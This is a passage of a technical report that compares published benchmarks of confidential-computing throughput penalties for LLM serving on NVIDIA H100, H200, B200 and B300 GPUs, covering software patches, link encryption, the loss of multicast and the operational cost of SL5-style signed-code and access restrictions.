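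Anonym, Mozilla's advertising technology subsidiary, measured larger losses in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The tests used one H100 on Google Cloud to serve Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Protection reduced throughput by 15.0% with Mistral and 17.5% with Qwen. The paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by protected throughput instead of unprotected throughput.

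They also found that the average time to first token rose by 22% with Mistral and 28% with Qwen. These increases are mostly due to queueing. Requests for Mistral arrived at 10 per second, but the unprotected server finished only about 1.5 per second (its timings imply answers of about 1,000 tokens), so the average request waited 280 seconds for its first token. The protected server's lower throughput alone would lengthen the average wait by about 21% with Mistral and 26% with Qwen, so slower prefill accounts for almost none of the increase.

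In another test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests open, and the penalty was 10 to 17%. With Qwen, the protected server peaked at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests open, while the unprotected server peaked at 1.01 with 40 open. A developer who sizes a fleet from tests at low load could therefore run out of capacity sooner than expected. The team does not name its serving software, so it is unclear how much of the loss a better version would remove.

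Two of the Blackwell studies also tested Hopper. Yin and Wang ran a 27-billion-parameter model on one H200 with vLLM 0.22.1, and protection reduced throughput by 11%, from 3,497 to 3,106 tokens per second. Verma and Drean suggest planning for a slowdown of about 14% on busy Hopper servers.

### Blackwell

Results on Blackwell vary much more. Verma and Drean compared stock vLLM with two serving programs that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode, SGLang (an open-source alternative to vLLM) and TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA's own). Confidential mode raised the time per output token by as little as 1% with the adapted software, but by 118% with stock vLLM serving one request at a time.

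| Source | GPU | Model | Software | Load | Throughput penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | One B300 | Gemma 4 31B | Stock vLLM | 8 requests | 11–22% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6 | Stock vLLM | 1–32 requests | 30–48% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | vLLM | 1.19 requests per second | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Two dense models, 27 and 31 billion weights | Stock vLLM | Busy server | 13–14% |
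| Yin and Wang | B300 | Two mixture-of-experts models, 26 and 35 billion weights | Stock vLLM | Busy server | 25–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | Stock SGLang | 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | Stock SGLang, no overlap | 16–64 requests | 2–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Patched SGLang | 1–32 requests | Under 1% |
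| NVIDIA | Several B300s | Qwen3.5-397B | Patched SGLang | 4–256 requests | 1.0–7.5% |

The 1% penalty that Yin and Wang measured with GPT-OSS-120B is weak evidence about capacity. Their test sent only 1.19 requests per second, which the server could keep up with in either mode, so throughput was bound to be almost the same in both. The upper end of their range is also too low. Elsewhere in the paper, they report slowdowns on single B300s that amount to penalties of 36 to 41% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 23 to 59% for a version of GLM-4.7-Flash that uses speculative decoding.

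NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance for protected serving, but performance fell by 2% or less in only two of the fourteen settings it tested. The average loss was about 5% with 1,024-token prompts and about 3% with 8,192-token prompts. NVIDIA says it measured time to first token but doesn't report it in its results table.

### Software makes the largest difference

On the same B200, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of up to 39% with the released version of SGLang and less than 1% with a patched one. As in vLLM, confidential computing blocks the released version's scheduler during the token copy, which prevents it from overlapping steps. The patch moves the wait to a separate worker thread. At 64 requests, the blocked scheduler also increased the time to first token from 259 to 409 ms.

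The patch explains only part of the difference between the two results, because they come from different models. The patched server ran a model with nine times as many weights. Each step takes longer on a larger model, so a delay of a few milliseconds would have slowed it proportionally less even without the patch. In a more direct test on a single GPU, the patch cut the time per output token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, roughly the unprotected level. Asad and Grunseid do not name the model in that test, but the times are close to those of Qwen3-8B, the model with the 39% loss.

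Nemotron lost only 2 to 3% without the patch because it had no overlap for confidential computing to disrupt. Each of its steps depends on the state left by the previous one, so SGLang turns off the overlap for this model with or without protection.

### Short decoding steps lose the most

Many of the other differences follow from how long each decoding step takes. On stock software, protection adds a delay to every step, and the delay depends only weakly on how much work the GPU does. If a step takes T without protection and the delay is d, the server loses d ÷ (T + d) of its decoding throughput. In Yin and Wang's B300 test with 128 requests, T was 21.5 ms and d was 8.7 ms. The formula gives a loss of 29%, close to the 26% they measured. If the steps were three times as long and the delay stayed the same, the loss would be 12%.

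A faster GPU shortens T but not d, so the relative penalty grows. The workload that lost 26% on the B300 lost about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000, although the two machines needed different versions of vLLM. Zhu and colleagues' table shows the same effect, though milder, between the H100 and the faster H200. d can also be larger on Blackwell, because protection adds more time to each kernel submission than on Hopper. The faster chip is still the better choice for a protected fleet, because in matched tests with protection on, the B300 delivered 1.55 to 3.8 times the throughput of the RTX Pro 6000.

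Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their weights for each token, so their steps are short. Yin and Wang attribute the higher penalty to additional small transfers between CPU and GPU, which they say expert routing causes, rather than to short steps. Their explanation can be checked by using their throughput figures to calculate how much time protection added.

| Model | Time per 1,000 tokens, protection off | Time added by protection | Throughput penalty |
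|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, dense | 424 ms | 70 ms | 14% |
| Gemma 4 26B, mixture of experts | 179 ms | 68 ms | 28% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, dense | 303 ms | 45 ms | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, mixture of experts | 189 ms | 62 ms | 25% |

The two Gemma models lost almost the same amount of time, so if both ran at the same load, the shorter steps alone can explain why the percentage penalty doubled. For the Qwen pair, additional transfers may also have contributed.

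When a server handles more requests at once, each step does more work and the relative slowdown from protection is smaller. Verma and Drean measured this on eight B300s, using unmodified vLLM to run Kimi K2.6, a large open model.

| Requests at once | Increase in time per output token | Throughput penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1, short prompts | 118% | 48% |
| 4, short prompts | 99% | 48% |
| 16, long prompts | 69% | 37% |
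| 32, long prompts | 49% | 30% |

The prompts became longer as the load rose, so the table mixes the effects of prompt length and load. In another comparison with the same model, software and number of GPUs, the penalty was 54% with one request, 57% with four and 32% with 128. At one and four requests, these results differ from the table's by 6 to 9 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how far off a single measurement can be.

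**Request length.** Verma and Drean measured a 22% penalty for Gemma 4 31B with eight requests at once and prompts and answers of 128 tokens each. The penalty fell to 11% with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 512. Long prompts add prefill work, which runs at nearly full speed on a protected GPU, and a larger KV cache makes each decoding step longer. The pattern may not hold once patches have removed the delay. Asad and Grunseid tested ten combinations of prompt and answer length on a patched B200. The median loss was 1.2%, and the worst was 6.5%, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024. They attributed this to more data moving between CPU and GPU.

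### When more load makes it worse

A higher load does not always reduce the penalty on stock software. In Asad and Grunseid's test of Qwen3-8B on stock SGLang, the penalty grew from 34% at 16 requests to 39% at 64. Their throughput figures imply that protection added about 2.2 ms per step at 16 requests and 3.7 ms at 64. They did not test why, but the rise would be explained if the server cannot overlap the CPU's work with the GPU's. The CPU does some work for each request in the batch, so such a server waits longer as the batch grows.

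On patched software and several GPUs, the penalty tends to start low and rise as the batch grows. In NVIDIA's tests with short prompts, it rose from 2.0% at 4 requests to 7.5% at 128, then fell to 4.6% at 256. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200s with patched SGLang, it rose from about zero to 5.4%. Once the patches have removed the delay per step, most of the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, which takes up a growing share of each step as the batch grows. A single GPU has no such traffic, and the patched server showed no rise on one GPU up to 32 requests. This explanation is less certain for NVIDIA's server, because NVIDIA did not break down its loss and its results with long prompts follow no clear trend.

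### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by guessing its next few tokens with a method that needs little compute, often a much smaller model. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, and the server keeps those before the first wrong one. When the guesses are good, the server gets several tokens from one pass through the weights.

The guessing and checking in speculative decoding require more exchanges between CPU and GPU, and protection slows each one. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. If these are increases in time per output token, like most of their decoding figures, the throughput penalty rises from about 17–21% to 41%. In Yin and Wang's tests of GLM-4.7-Flash, the 59% loss occurred with a single request and heavy use of speculative decoding.

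By Verma and Drean's figures, speculative decoding still makes a protected server faster if it would speed up an unprotected one by more than about 35 to 40%. They advise operators to measure the speed-up under protection before relying on it. Neither team gives a separate result for speculative decoding on patched software, where it might perform considerably better.

### What the fixes recover

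The simplest fix is a single setting that turns off vLLM's overlap. Moving the blocked copy to a worker thread takes about 30 lines of code and keeps the overlap. Yin and Wang tried both fixes on a B300. Throughput is in tokens per second.

| Fix and test | Protected, before | Protected, after | Unprotected | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap off, dense model, 128 requests | 3,550 | 4,104 | 4,522 | 57% |
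| Overlap off, same model and load, later sweep | 3,629 | 3,856 | 4,653 | 22% |
| Overlap off, mixture-of-experts model | 3,981 | 4,296 | 5,282 | 24% |
| Worker thread, dense model, 128 requests | 3,629 | 3,942 | 4,653 | 31% |
| Worker thread, dense model, 512 requests | 5,026 | 5,518 | 6,020 | 49% |

Yin and Wang's figures show that at 512 requests, the worker-thread patch recovered about half of the throughput lost to protection, 492 of 994 tokens per second, cutting the penalty from 16.5% to 8.3%. They write that it recovers up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched server's share of the unprotected throughput (5,518 of 6,020 tokens per second).

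They also put the remaining slowdown from protection at about 1% when the overlap is off on both the protected and unprotected servers. An operator without protection would leave the overlap on, because it makes the server 9% faster. The protected server is still 9% slower than an unprotected one with the overlap on.

On an H200, the worker thread raised protected throughput by 6 to 7%. That gain would reduce the 11% loss that Yin and Wang measured there to about 5 or 6%.

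It is not clear why the worker thread recovers nearly all of the loss in Asad and Grunseid's tests but only half in Yin and Wang's. The teams used different serving programs, and Asad and Grunseid combined the thread with other changes. Yin and Wang believe their remaining loss occurs because confidential mode prevents overlap on the GPU itself, however the CPU's work is organised. They expect only CUDA graphs spanning several steps, or TDISP, to recover it.

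Other fixes have less evidence behind them:

- TensorRT-LLM uses ordinary memory in place of pinned memory for some copies. Verma and Drean credit this for part of its lead over vLLM but do not measure it separately.
- FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels that SGLang uses, now reads a clock that stays reliable in confidential mode. NVIDIA gives no figure for the gain.
- SGLang can also use CUDA graphs for prefill. With Nemotron and 16 requests, this cut the time to first token from 1,114 to 380 ms on Asad and Grunseid's protected server and from 1,058 to 355 ms on the unprotected one. Users benefit, but the gap between the two servers hardly changes.
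- Tinfoil has begun to adapt vLLM and reports 40% less overhead with Gemma in some experiments.

### NVIDIA's baseline and the state of the patches

NVIDIA ran its unprotected server without SGLang's "--enable-symm-mem" option. SGLang's *environment variables* page links this option to symmetric memory in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. Symmetric memory gives each GPU in a group a matching block of memory that the others can access. According to PyTorch's documentation, programs can also use symmetric memory for multicast on hardware that supports it. Multicast lets the switch that connects the GPUs send one piece of data to several of them at once. Slides by Wen and Jeaugey (2026) show the matching memory blocks joined by multicast in this switch. Confidential mode disables multicast on Blackwell.

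NVIDIA's baseline therefore left out one route to multicast, a feature that only unprotected servers can use. Its penalties of 1.0 to 7.5% may understate the loss compared with the fastest unprotected setup. The choice is not unusual, since SGLang leaves the option off by default. NVIDIA published no results with the option on and does not specify whether its unprotected server used multicast another way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

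It is also unclear which of the patches ordinary users now get. NVIDIA tested SGLang 0.5.12 with one extra patch for SGLang and one for FlashInfer. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the worker thread was not yet standard in released serving software, although developers were working on it. SGLang has since passed version 1.0. Its December 2026 list of settings includes none for confidential computing, but the software might detect the mode automatically, so the patches may still have been merged. Neither Yin and Wang nor Verma and Drean report that the vLLM project has adopted their changes. Operators therefore need to check that their version includes the worker thread before counting on a low penalty.

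New features could also widen the gap again. SGLang now has an optional method for exchanging cached data between GPUs that requires multicast, so GPUs without multicast still use the older method.

### Figures for planning

For Blackwell with patched software, a planner could assume a throughput penalty of about 5%, with a likely range of 1 to 8%. The penalty averages 4% across NVIDIA's fourteen settings, and Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU results are mostly below that. An operator who has applied only Yin and Wang's fixes to vLLM should expect 8 to 19%. With stock software, a realistic penalty is 15 to 40% on busy servers and about half on servers that handle only a few requests at once. On Hopper, most results fall between 5 and 17%, nearly all of them measured without patches.

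The evidence for these ranges is thin. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once, and Verma and Drean generally ran one test per setting. Results can vary a lot between runs. With default settings, Yin and Wang measured penalties of 13, 21, 22 and 26% for the same 27-billion-weight model on the B300. They attribute part of the difference to start-up effects, which only some runs included.

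The studies report averages and medians, but almost nothing about the slowest requests. Wang and colleagues point out that they have no 90th or 99th percentile figures. If a blocked copy occasionally took much longer than usual, the median would barely change, but the delay could hold up any job that has to wait for its slowest request.

Each result also comes from a single machine. A fleet has to distribute requests among many servers, replace those that fail, and attest each new one before it receives the weights. Many operators run prefill and decode on separate servers and send the KV cache between them. Asad and Grunseid expect this transfer to be harder under confidential computing, because the network card can no longer exchange data with the GPU directly, but they did not measure it.

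## What does encrypting the links between chips and servers cost?

Link encryption doesn't slow inference when a model fits on one GPU, because no data travels between GPUs. On eight Blackwell GPUs with patched software, Asad and Grunseid measured throughput losses ranging from about 3% with long answers to 14% with short ones, and encryption probably causes only part of that. None of the Hopper and Blackwell studies measured the effect of encrypting links between servers.

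### How Hopper and Blackwell protect the links

Hopper's multi-GPU mode puts all eight GPUs of a server, and the four switches that connect them, in one confidential virtual machine. When NVIDIA announced the mode, it said it had left NVLink unencrypted for better performance. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, so the switches are part of the trusted area.

On Blackwell, each GPU encrypts what it sends over NVLink, so the switches pass on data they cannot read and are no longer part of the trusted area. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires encryption on every connection between chips in a weight enclave, so Hopper's multi-GPU mode would not meet that requirement.

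According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has cryptographic hardware that works at or near the full speed of the links. That speed applies only to the encryption itself. Encryption also prevents switches from calculating with the data, because they cannot read it, and Verma and Drean explain that Blackwell's confidential mode therefore turns multicast off.

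### All-reduce with and without multicast

Without help from the switch, GPUs can perform the all-reduce that tensor parallelism needs in a ring. The partial sums travel round once while each GPU adds its share, then the finished sums travel round again. NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot* gives a total of 2N − 2 steps for N GPUs, or 14 steps for eight GPUs. The GPUs have to stay synchronised at each step.

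With multicast, two steps are enough for any number of GPUs:

1. Each GPU takes responsibility for one slice of the result. The others send it their partial values for that slice, and it adds them up.
2. Each GPU sends its finished slice to the switch once, and the switch delivers it to all the others at the same time.

NVIDIA says this can make an all-reduce nearly three times as fast, with the largest gains for small messages. With eight GPUs, it also cuts the data each GPU sends and receives from 3.5 times the size of the result to twice its size.

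The switch can also do the adding, which leaves more of each GPU free for the model's calculations. NVIDIA's *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27* reports that a ring can occupy 16 or more of a GPU's processing units, while adding in the network needs six or fewer. Those figures are for large training systems, where the switches between servers also do some of the adding.

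A protected Blackwell server can use neither method. Its GPUs send encrypted data directly to one another and do all the arithmetic themselves. Some fast kernels also stop working because they are written to use multicast, even if they use little of it. One of these kernels combines the all-reduce with the normalisation step that follows, and NVIDIA's patch for SGLang keeps it running by giving it ordinary shared GPU memory.

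None of the studies measures how much performance a serving fleet loses without multicast. In their tests on a large model, Asad and Grunseid used the same all-reduce method with protection on and off, and only the combined kernel differed. The penalties they report therefore include little of the speed that an unprotected server might gain from multicast. NVIDIA's benchmark has a similar gap because its baseline ran without symmetric memory.

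By a rough calculation, the omission could amount to 6% of a step, about as much as the largest penalty in NVIDIA's benchmark. NVIDIA reports that symmetric memory makes communication on eight-GPU systems up to 2.5 times as fast for small and medium messages. If all-reduces take up 10% of a step without it, that speedup would cut them to 4% of the original step time. The real figure is probably lower than 6%, because 2.5 is a best case and some of the gain doesn't depend on multicast.

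### Bandwidth and delay

Asad and Grunseid tested the links on four B200s without running a model. Expert parallelism needs all-to-all communication, in which each GPU sends different data to every other GPU.

| Test on four B200s | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from another GPU, copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Writing to another GPU, copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
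| Reading from another GPU, processing units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Writing to another GPU, processing units | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | 3.9 times as long |

The first four speeds are too high for four GPUs' links to carry at once, so each is presumably the sum of separate tests of each pair of GPUs. The paper reports a 10% loss for both the all-reduce and the all-to-all, but its speeds imply losses of 16% and 13% respectively, so either the speeds or the percentages are wrong.

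Verma and Drean found a similar loss of bandwidth on Blackwell, 11% for large transfers. They also measured a 6% loss on Hopper, even though its links carry unencrypted data.

Encryption seems to add little delay for small messages. Verma and Drean measured an extra delay in confidential mode of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. They conclude that the GPU's secure firmware does some fixed bookkeeping for each exchange in this mode, whether or not the link is encrypted, but they could not confirm this because the firmware is closed.

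In Asad and Grunseid's test, protection added 10.8 microseconds to a small write, close to the 12 microseconds it adds to a kernel submission. Both teams may have measured the delay protection adds when the CPU starts an exchange more than the delay it adds to the exchange itself.

That difference matters for serving because tensor parallelism normally needs two all-reduces per layer, so a model with 60 layers needs 120 for each decoding step. An extra 10 microseconds on each would add 1.2 ms per step. When Asad and Grunseid served one request at a time on eight B200s, a token took 5.8 ms without protection, so an extra 1.2 ms would have cut throughput by about 17%. The protected server was actually 2% faster, which is within the noise.

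CUDA graphs are a likely reason, because they let one submission start a series of exchanges. Verma and Drean expect the delay to be hard to remove in software, but the eight-GPU result suggests that patched software already avoids most of it, although the two teams used different all-reduces.

### Results for a 229-billion-weight model

The best evidence on a split model comes from Asad and Grunseid's tests of MiniMax-M2.7 with patched SGLang. They ran one standard workload five times in each mode, with 32 concurrent requests, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. The median penalty on eight GPUs was 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another, and on four GPUs it was 1.5%. They attribute the lower figure to fewer GPUs taking part in each all-reduce.

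The four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of the eight, so a developer would have good reason to prefer the narrower split even without protection. At 64 requests, the unprotected eight-GPU server produced 4,170 tokens per second, while two four-GPU copies with 32 requests each would together produce about 4,900. Protection lowers these figures to about 3,940 and 4,840, so the advantage of the narrower split grows from 18% to 23%.

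A model can be split over fewer GPUs only if its weights and KV cache still fit in their memory. MiniMax-M2.7 uses only 6 billion weights per token, which leaves little work to share among eight GPUs. A model that uses many more weights per token would gain more from being split over that many GPUs.

### Short answers cost more

The penalty depends strongly on answer length. Asad and Grunseid varied only the answer length, keeping the prompts at 1,024 tokens and the load at 32 requests on eight GPUs. The last column, calculated from their throughput figures, gives the extra time the protected server needed for every 32 requests.

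| Answer length | Tokens/s, protection off | Tokens/s, protection on | Throughput penalty | Time added per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 2,048 tokens, single run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.28 s |
| 2,048 tokens, five runs, first session | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.95 s |
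| 2,048 tokens, five runs, second session | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% | 0.73 s |

The 1.1% comes from a single run, and single runs vary by about two percentage points. The penalty was about 3% in the repeated runs, so the fall from 14.4% to 1.1% somewhat overstates the effect.

Apart from that run, the added time barely changes as answers become eight times as long. The server seems to lose about 25 ms once per request and very little per token, so the average loss per token falls as answers get longer.

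Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to the encrypted all-reduces during prefill, when the GPUs exchange results for the whole prompt, which loads the links heavily. In decode, they exchange results for only one token per request, and the time this takes is hidden by the wait for memory. Asad and Grunseid also report that the protected GPUs were busier than the unprotected ones, which they take as a sign of encryption work. But a GPU also counts as busy while it waits for data from another GPU.

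Their other results don't fit this explanation well. If encrypted prefill traffic caused the loss, protection should add more time when prompts are longer. With 1,024-token answers, protection added 0.71 seconds per 32 requests for 1,024-token prompts and 0.55 seconds for 4,096-token prompts. With 32,768-token prompts and 16 requests at once, it caused no measurable slowdown.

The link speeds support the same conclusion. Losing 16 to 18% of bandwidth makes a transfer take about 19 to 22% longer. Extrapolating from the throughput figures gives a prefill time of roughly 2.5 seconds per 32 requests on the unprotected server. Even if the GPUs had only exchanged data during that time, slower links would have added only about half a second.

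Something else must therefore add time at the start of each request. The cause is probably specific to multi-GPU mode, because a single patched GPU lost less than 1% with the same prompts and answers of 256 tokens, though with a different model. Submissions are one possible cause, since each took about 31 microseconds in a confidential group of eight GPUs. According to Verma and Drean, a prefill or decoding step involves hundreds to thousands of submissions, and 800 would account for 25 ms.

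Asad and Grunseid treat the remaining loss as a hardware limit that software cannot reduce. If submissions cause much of it, better software could still recover some. For now, an operator can expect a loss of about 3 to 5% on eight GPUs when answers are long, and up to 15% when they are short. The loss could fall above or below this range when a model reads a long document and gives a one-line answer, because none of the tests used answers shorter than 256 tokens.

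### Tensor and expert parallelism

Asad and Grunseid also compared two ways of splitting a model across GPUs as prompts got longer. They ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with tensor parallelism across pairs of GPUs for the attention layers and expert parallelism for the rest. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism, so each GPU handled attention for its own share of the requests and only the experts were spread across the GPUs. Both servers handled 32 requests at once with answers of 256 tokens. The added times are again calculated from the throughput figures.

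| Prompt length | MiniMax, with tensor parallelism: penalty | Time added per 32 requests | Qwen, without: penalty | Time added per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.9% | 0.8 s |

With tensor parallelism, the GPUs have to add up their attention results for every token of the prompt, so longer prompts mean more encrypted traffic. Without it, each GPU completes the attention calculation alone. The time added by encryption then stays roughly level as prompts get longer, while the total work grows, so the percentage overhead falls. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend expert parallelism for long prompts.

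The comparison is not conclusive because the models differ in size and the servers differ in number of GPUs. Qwen3.5-397B uses almost three times as many weights per token, so the GPUs have more arithmetic to overlap with communication. Expert parallelism also sends data between GPUs for every prompt token, and the study does not explain why that traffic added no time. During decode, it sends many small messages, which the extra delay affects most.

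The figures for tensor parallelism also conflict with the eight-GPU result for 32,768-token prompts. If the 3.1 seconds applied there, the server would have lost about 5%, but it lost nothing. For the comparison in the table, Asad and Grunseid switched off the overlap and the CUDA graphs for prefill. Some of the growth may therefore come from the extra commands the CPU had to send, and an operator who leaves those features on may see less of it.

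### Four-way and eight-way splits on stock software

On unpatched software, a wide split is much more expensive. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on B300s with stock vLLM and tensor parallelism over four or eight GPUs:

| Requests at once | Penalty, four-way split | Penalty, eight-way split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

Verma and Drean attribute the difference to the larger number of exchanges between GPUs and the loss of multicast. Each layer has the same number of all-reduces in both cases, but each all-reduce involves more GPUs, and in a ring it takes 14 steps instead of 6.

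Shorter steps could also explain much of the larger penalty on eight GPUs, which finish a decoding step sooner than four. With one request, the same delay would produce penalties of 41% on four GPUs and 54% on eight if the unprotected step were about 40% shorter on eight. Verma and Drean give no absolute times to check this against. Either way, they advise operators who care about fast answers to run two four-way copies of a model instead of one eight-way copy.

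### Links between servers

The largest models and the most efficient serving methods use more than one server. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which moves data directly between network cards and GPU memory. Data must instead travel from the GPU through the encrypted bounce buffer to the CPU, over the network to the other server's CPU, and through a second bounce buffer to the other GPU.

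Encrypting these links mainly affects systems that run prefill and decode on separate machines. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the decoding server cannot start until the KV cache arrives, so the transfer increasingly determines the time to first token as prompts grow. Early systems copied the cache through CPU memory at both ends, until GPUDirect RDMA removed those copies. Securing the transfer brings the copies back and adds the work of encryption.

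Moving the cache slows inference even without encryption. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) tested vLLM on a server with eight AMD MI300X GPUs, four for prefill and four for decode. The transfer had an average overhead of 1.4 times in throughput and 1.9 times in time to first token. The overhead tended to be higher for short prompts, because the server had less computation to overlap with the transfer.

No study has measured the same arrangement under confidential computing. Yin and Wang leave InfiniBand and RDMA to future research, but the speeds they measured within one server allow a rough estimate. A 400-gigabit network connection carries 50 GB/s, so a KV cache of 1.1 GiB takes about 24 ms to cross it directly. Through a B300's bounce buffers, the same cache takes about 100 ms to leave the first GPU and another 100 ms to enter the second. The user would wait an extra 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the first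 token, depending on how much the two copies can overlap.

Throughput might suffer less. Suppose a model stores 100 KB of cache for each token and one GPU reads 20,000 prompt tokens per second (both numbers are invented). The GPU produces 2 GB of cache per second, well below the 11 or 12 GB/s that the encrypted path can carry. But copying this cache could compete with the small copies that the scheduler waits for at every step, as happened when Yin and Wang restored caches from CPU memory.

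The data also needs to be encrypted on the network, because the network card and the cables are outside the confidential virtual machine. A single CPU core in Asad and Grunseid's server can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s, so filling a 400-gigabit connection would take about four cores at each end. The Hopper and Blackwell studies did not measure encrypted InfiniBand or Ethernet between protected servers. The closest figure comes from Yin and Wang, who turned NVLink off and found that NVIDIA's communication library fell back to an ordinary network protocol and moved about 10 MB/s. This result shows how slow untuned software can be, but it came from inside one server and is a poor guide to what a properly configured network could do.

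A developer can avoid the problem by keeping both phases in one server. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s over encrypted NVLink. At that speed, transferring the 1.1 GiB cache would take just over 2 ms. They did not run the same test without protection, so we can't tell from this result how much encryption slows the link.

LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) calls separating prefill from decode crucial for large-scale expert parallelism. The library that sends tokens to their experts has one mode for high throughput in prefill and another for low delay in decode, and a server that mixes the phases cannot use both. When one server is not enough and the experts are spread across many, data for each token also has to cross the network in each expert layer. The advice to prefer expert parallelism therefore applies to protected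 groups of up to eight GPUs, the most that Blackwell's confidential mode supports. The cost for larger groups is unknown and could be high.

### Vera Rubin's rack-scale protection

NVIDIA's next generation would raise the limit from eight GPUs to 72. NVIDIA says confidential computing on the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends across the full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that every connection is encrypted, including all of NVLink. A developer could then spread experts over 72 GPUs, or move KV caches between prefill and decode, without using the slower path through the CPUs.

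So far this rests on the vendor's description, and VentureBeat gives no measured cost.

The specifications give some reason to expect communication to matter more. Per GPU, VentureBeat lists 2.5 times the GB300 rack's computing speed for inference but only twice its NVLink bandwidth. If each exchange is still delayed by an extra 10 microseconds or more, that delay will take up a larger share of each step as steps get shorter. Multicast would also help more, since a ring all-reduce across 72 GPUs takes 142 communication steps.

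### Traffic between buildings

The SL5 draft allows a lab's protected network to span several sites. At each connection between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two network encryptors in series, made by different suppliers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one supplier's firmware or key management still has to break the other device. Both encryptors must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. If the government cooperates, the draft suggests that labs instead use encryptors certified by the National Security Agency.

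The encryptors should have little effect on inference throughput. Each weight enclave has to fit in a single facility, so the GPUs that share a model never exchange data through the encryptors. The traffic between buildings would be mostly prompts and answers, and at four bytes per token, a million tokens per second is only 4 MB/s. The encryptors would add some delay to each request, but Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for it.

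The restrictions on the enclaves affect a fleet more. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves at different sites and requires any transfer above an enclave's outbound data limit to travel on encrypted physical media. If one site were full, a lab could not send a KV cache of several gigabytes to another, so the second site would have to reprocess the conversation from the start. A new model's weights would also have to reach each site on drives, which would delay its release there but not reduce throughput once it is running.

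Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states. They raise the question mainly because it affects training across sites. Inference depends on such links much less, since each site can hold complete copies of the model and serve requests on its own.

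## What do locked-down software and restricted operator access cost?

Locking down the serving software and keeping operators out barely change the time per token. A server checks a program's signature when it loads the program, not each time it generates a token, and blocking logins doesn't slow a working GPU. These restrictions mostly take up staff time and cause delays, because improvements reach the fleet later and faults take longer to find. Some related measures, such as separate caches for separate users, do use GPU time, and the amount depends on who the users are.

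### Only signed code may run

An engineer with ordinary access can log in to a server, edit a kernel and time it on the real model within minutes. Thiergart and colleagues rule this out inside a weight enclave in their SL5 draft, which blocks all software there by default. The lab must test each program with state attackers in mind and sign it before it can run. On the GPUs, this includes the compiled program for each individual operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The draft also bans interactive coding environments, where engineers run code as they write it.

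Serving teams change this code often. The patches that Asad and Grunseid tested altered how the server copies tokens, allocates memory, times kernels and combines results from several GPUs. Under the draft's rules, each of those changes would need tests and a new signature before it reached the fleet.

Some serving software also compiles kernels at startup for the exact model and GPU. These kernels have no signature, so the lab would have to compile every version it might need in a separate build system and sign each one. New outside releases, such as the next version of vLLM, also have to wait, because under the draft all outside data, including code, stays in a staging area until automated screening clears it. People review whatever the screening flags.

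Much of the tuning can move out of the enclave. The draft allows code that has not passed full human review to run in the rest of the protected network, but only on confined machines with few privileges. An engineer can tune a kernel there with random numbers in place of the real weights, because the weights' values hardly affect how long a matrix multiplication takes.

Random weights give less reliable timings for mixture-of-experts models, where the real weights determine how much work each expert gets, and for speculative decoding, where the speed-up depends on how many guessed tokens the real model accepts. To time these reliably, an engineer would have to write a benchmark, have it signed and run it inside the enclave.

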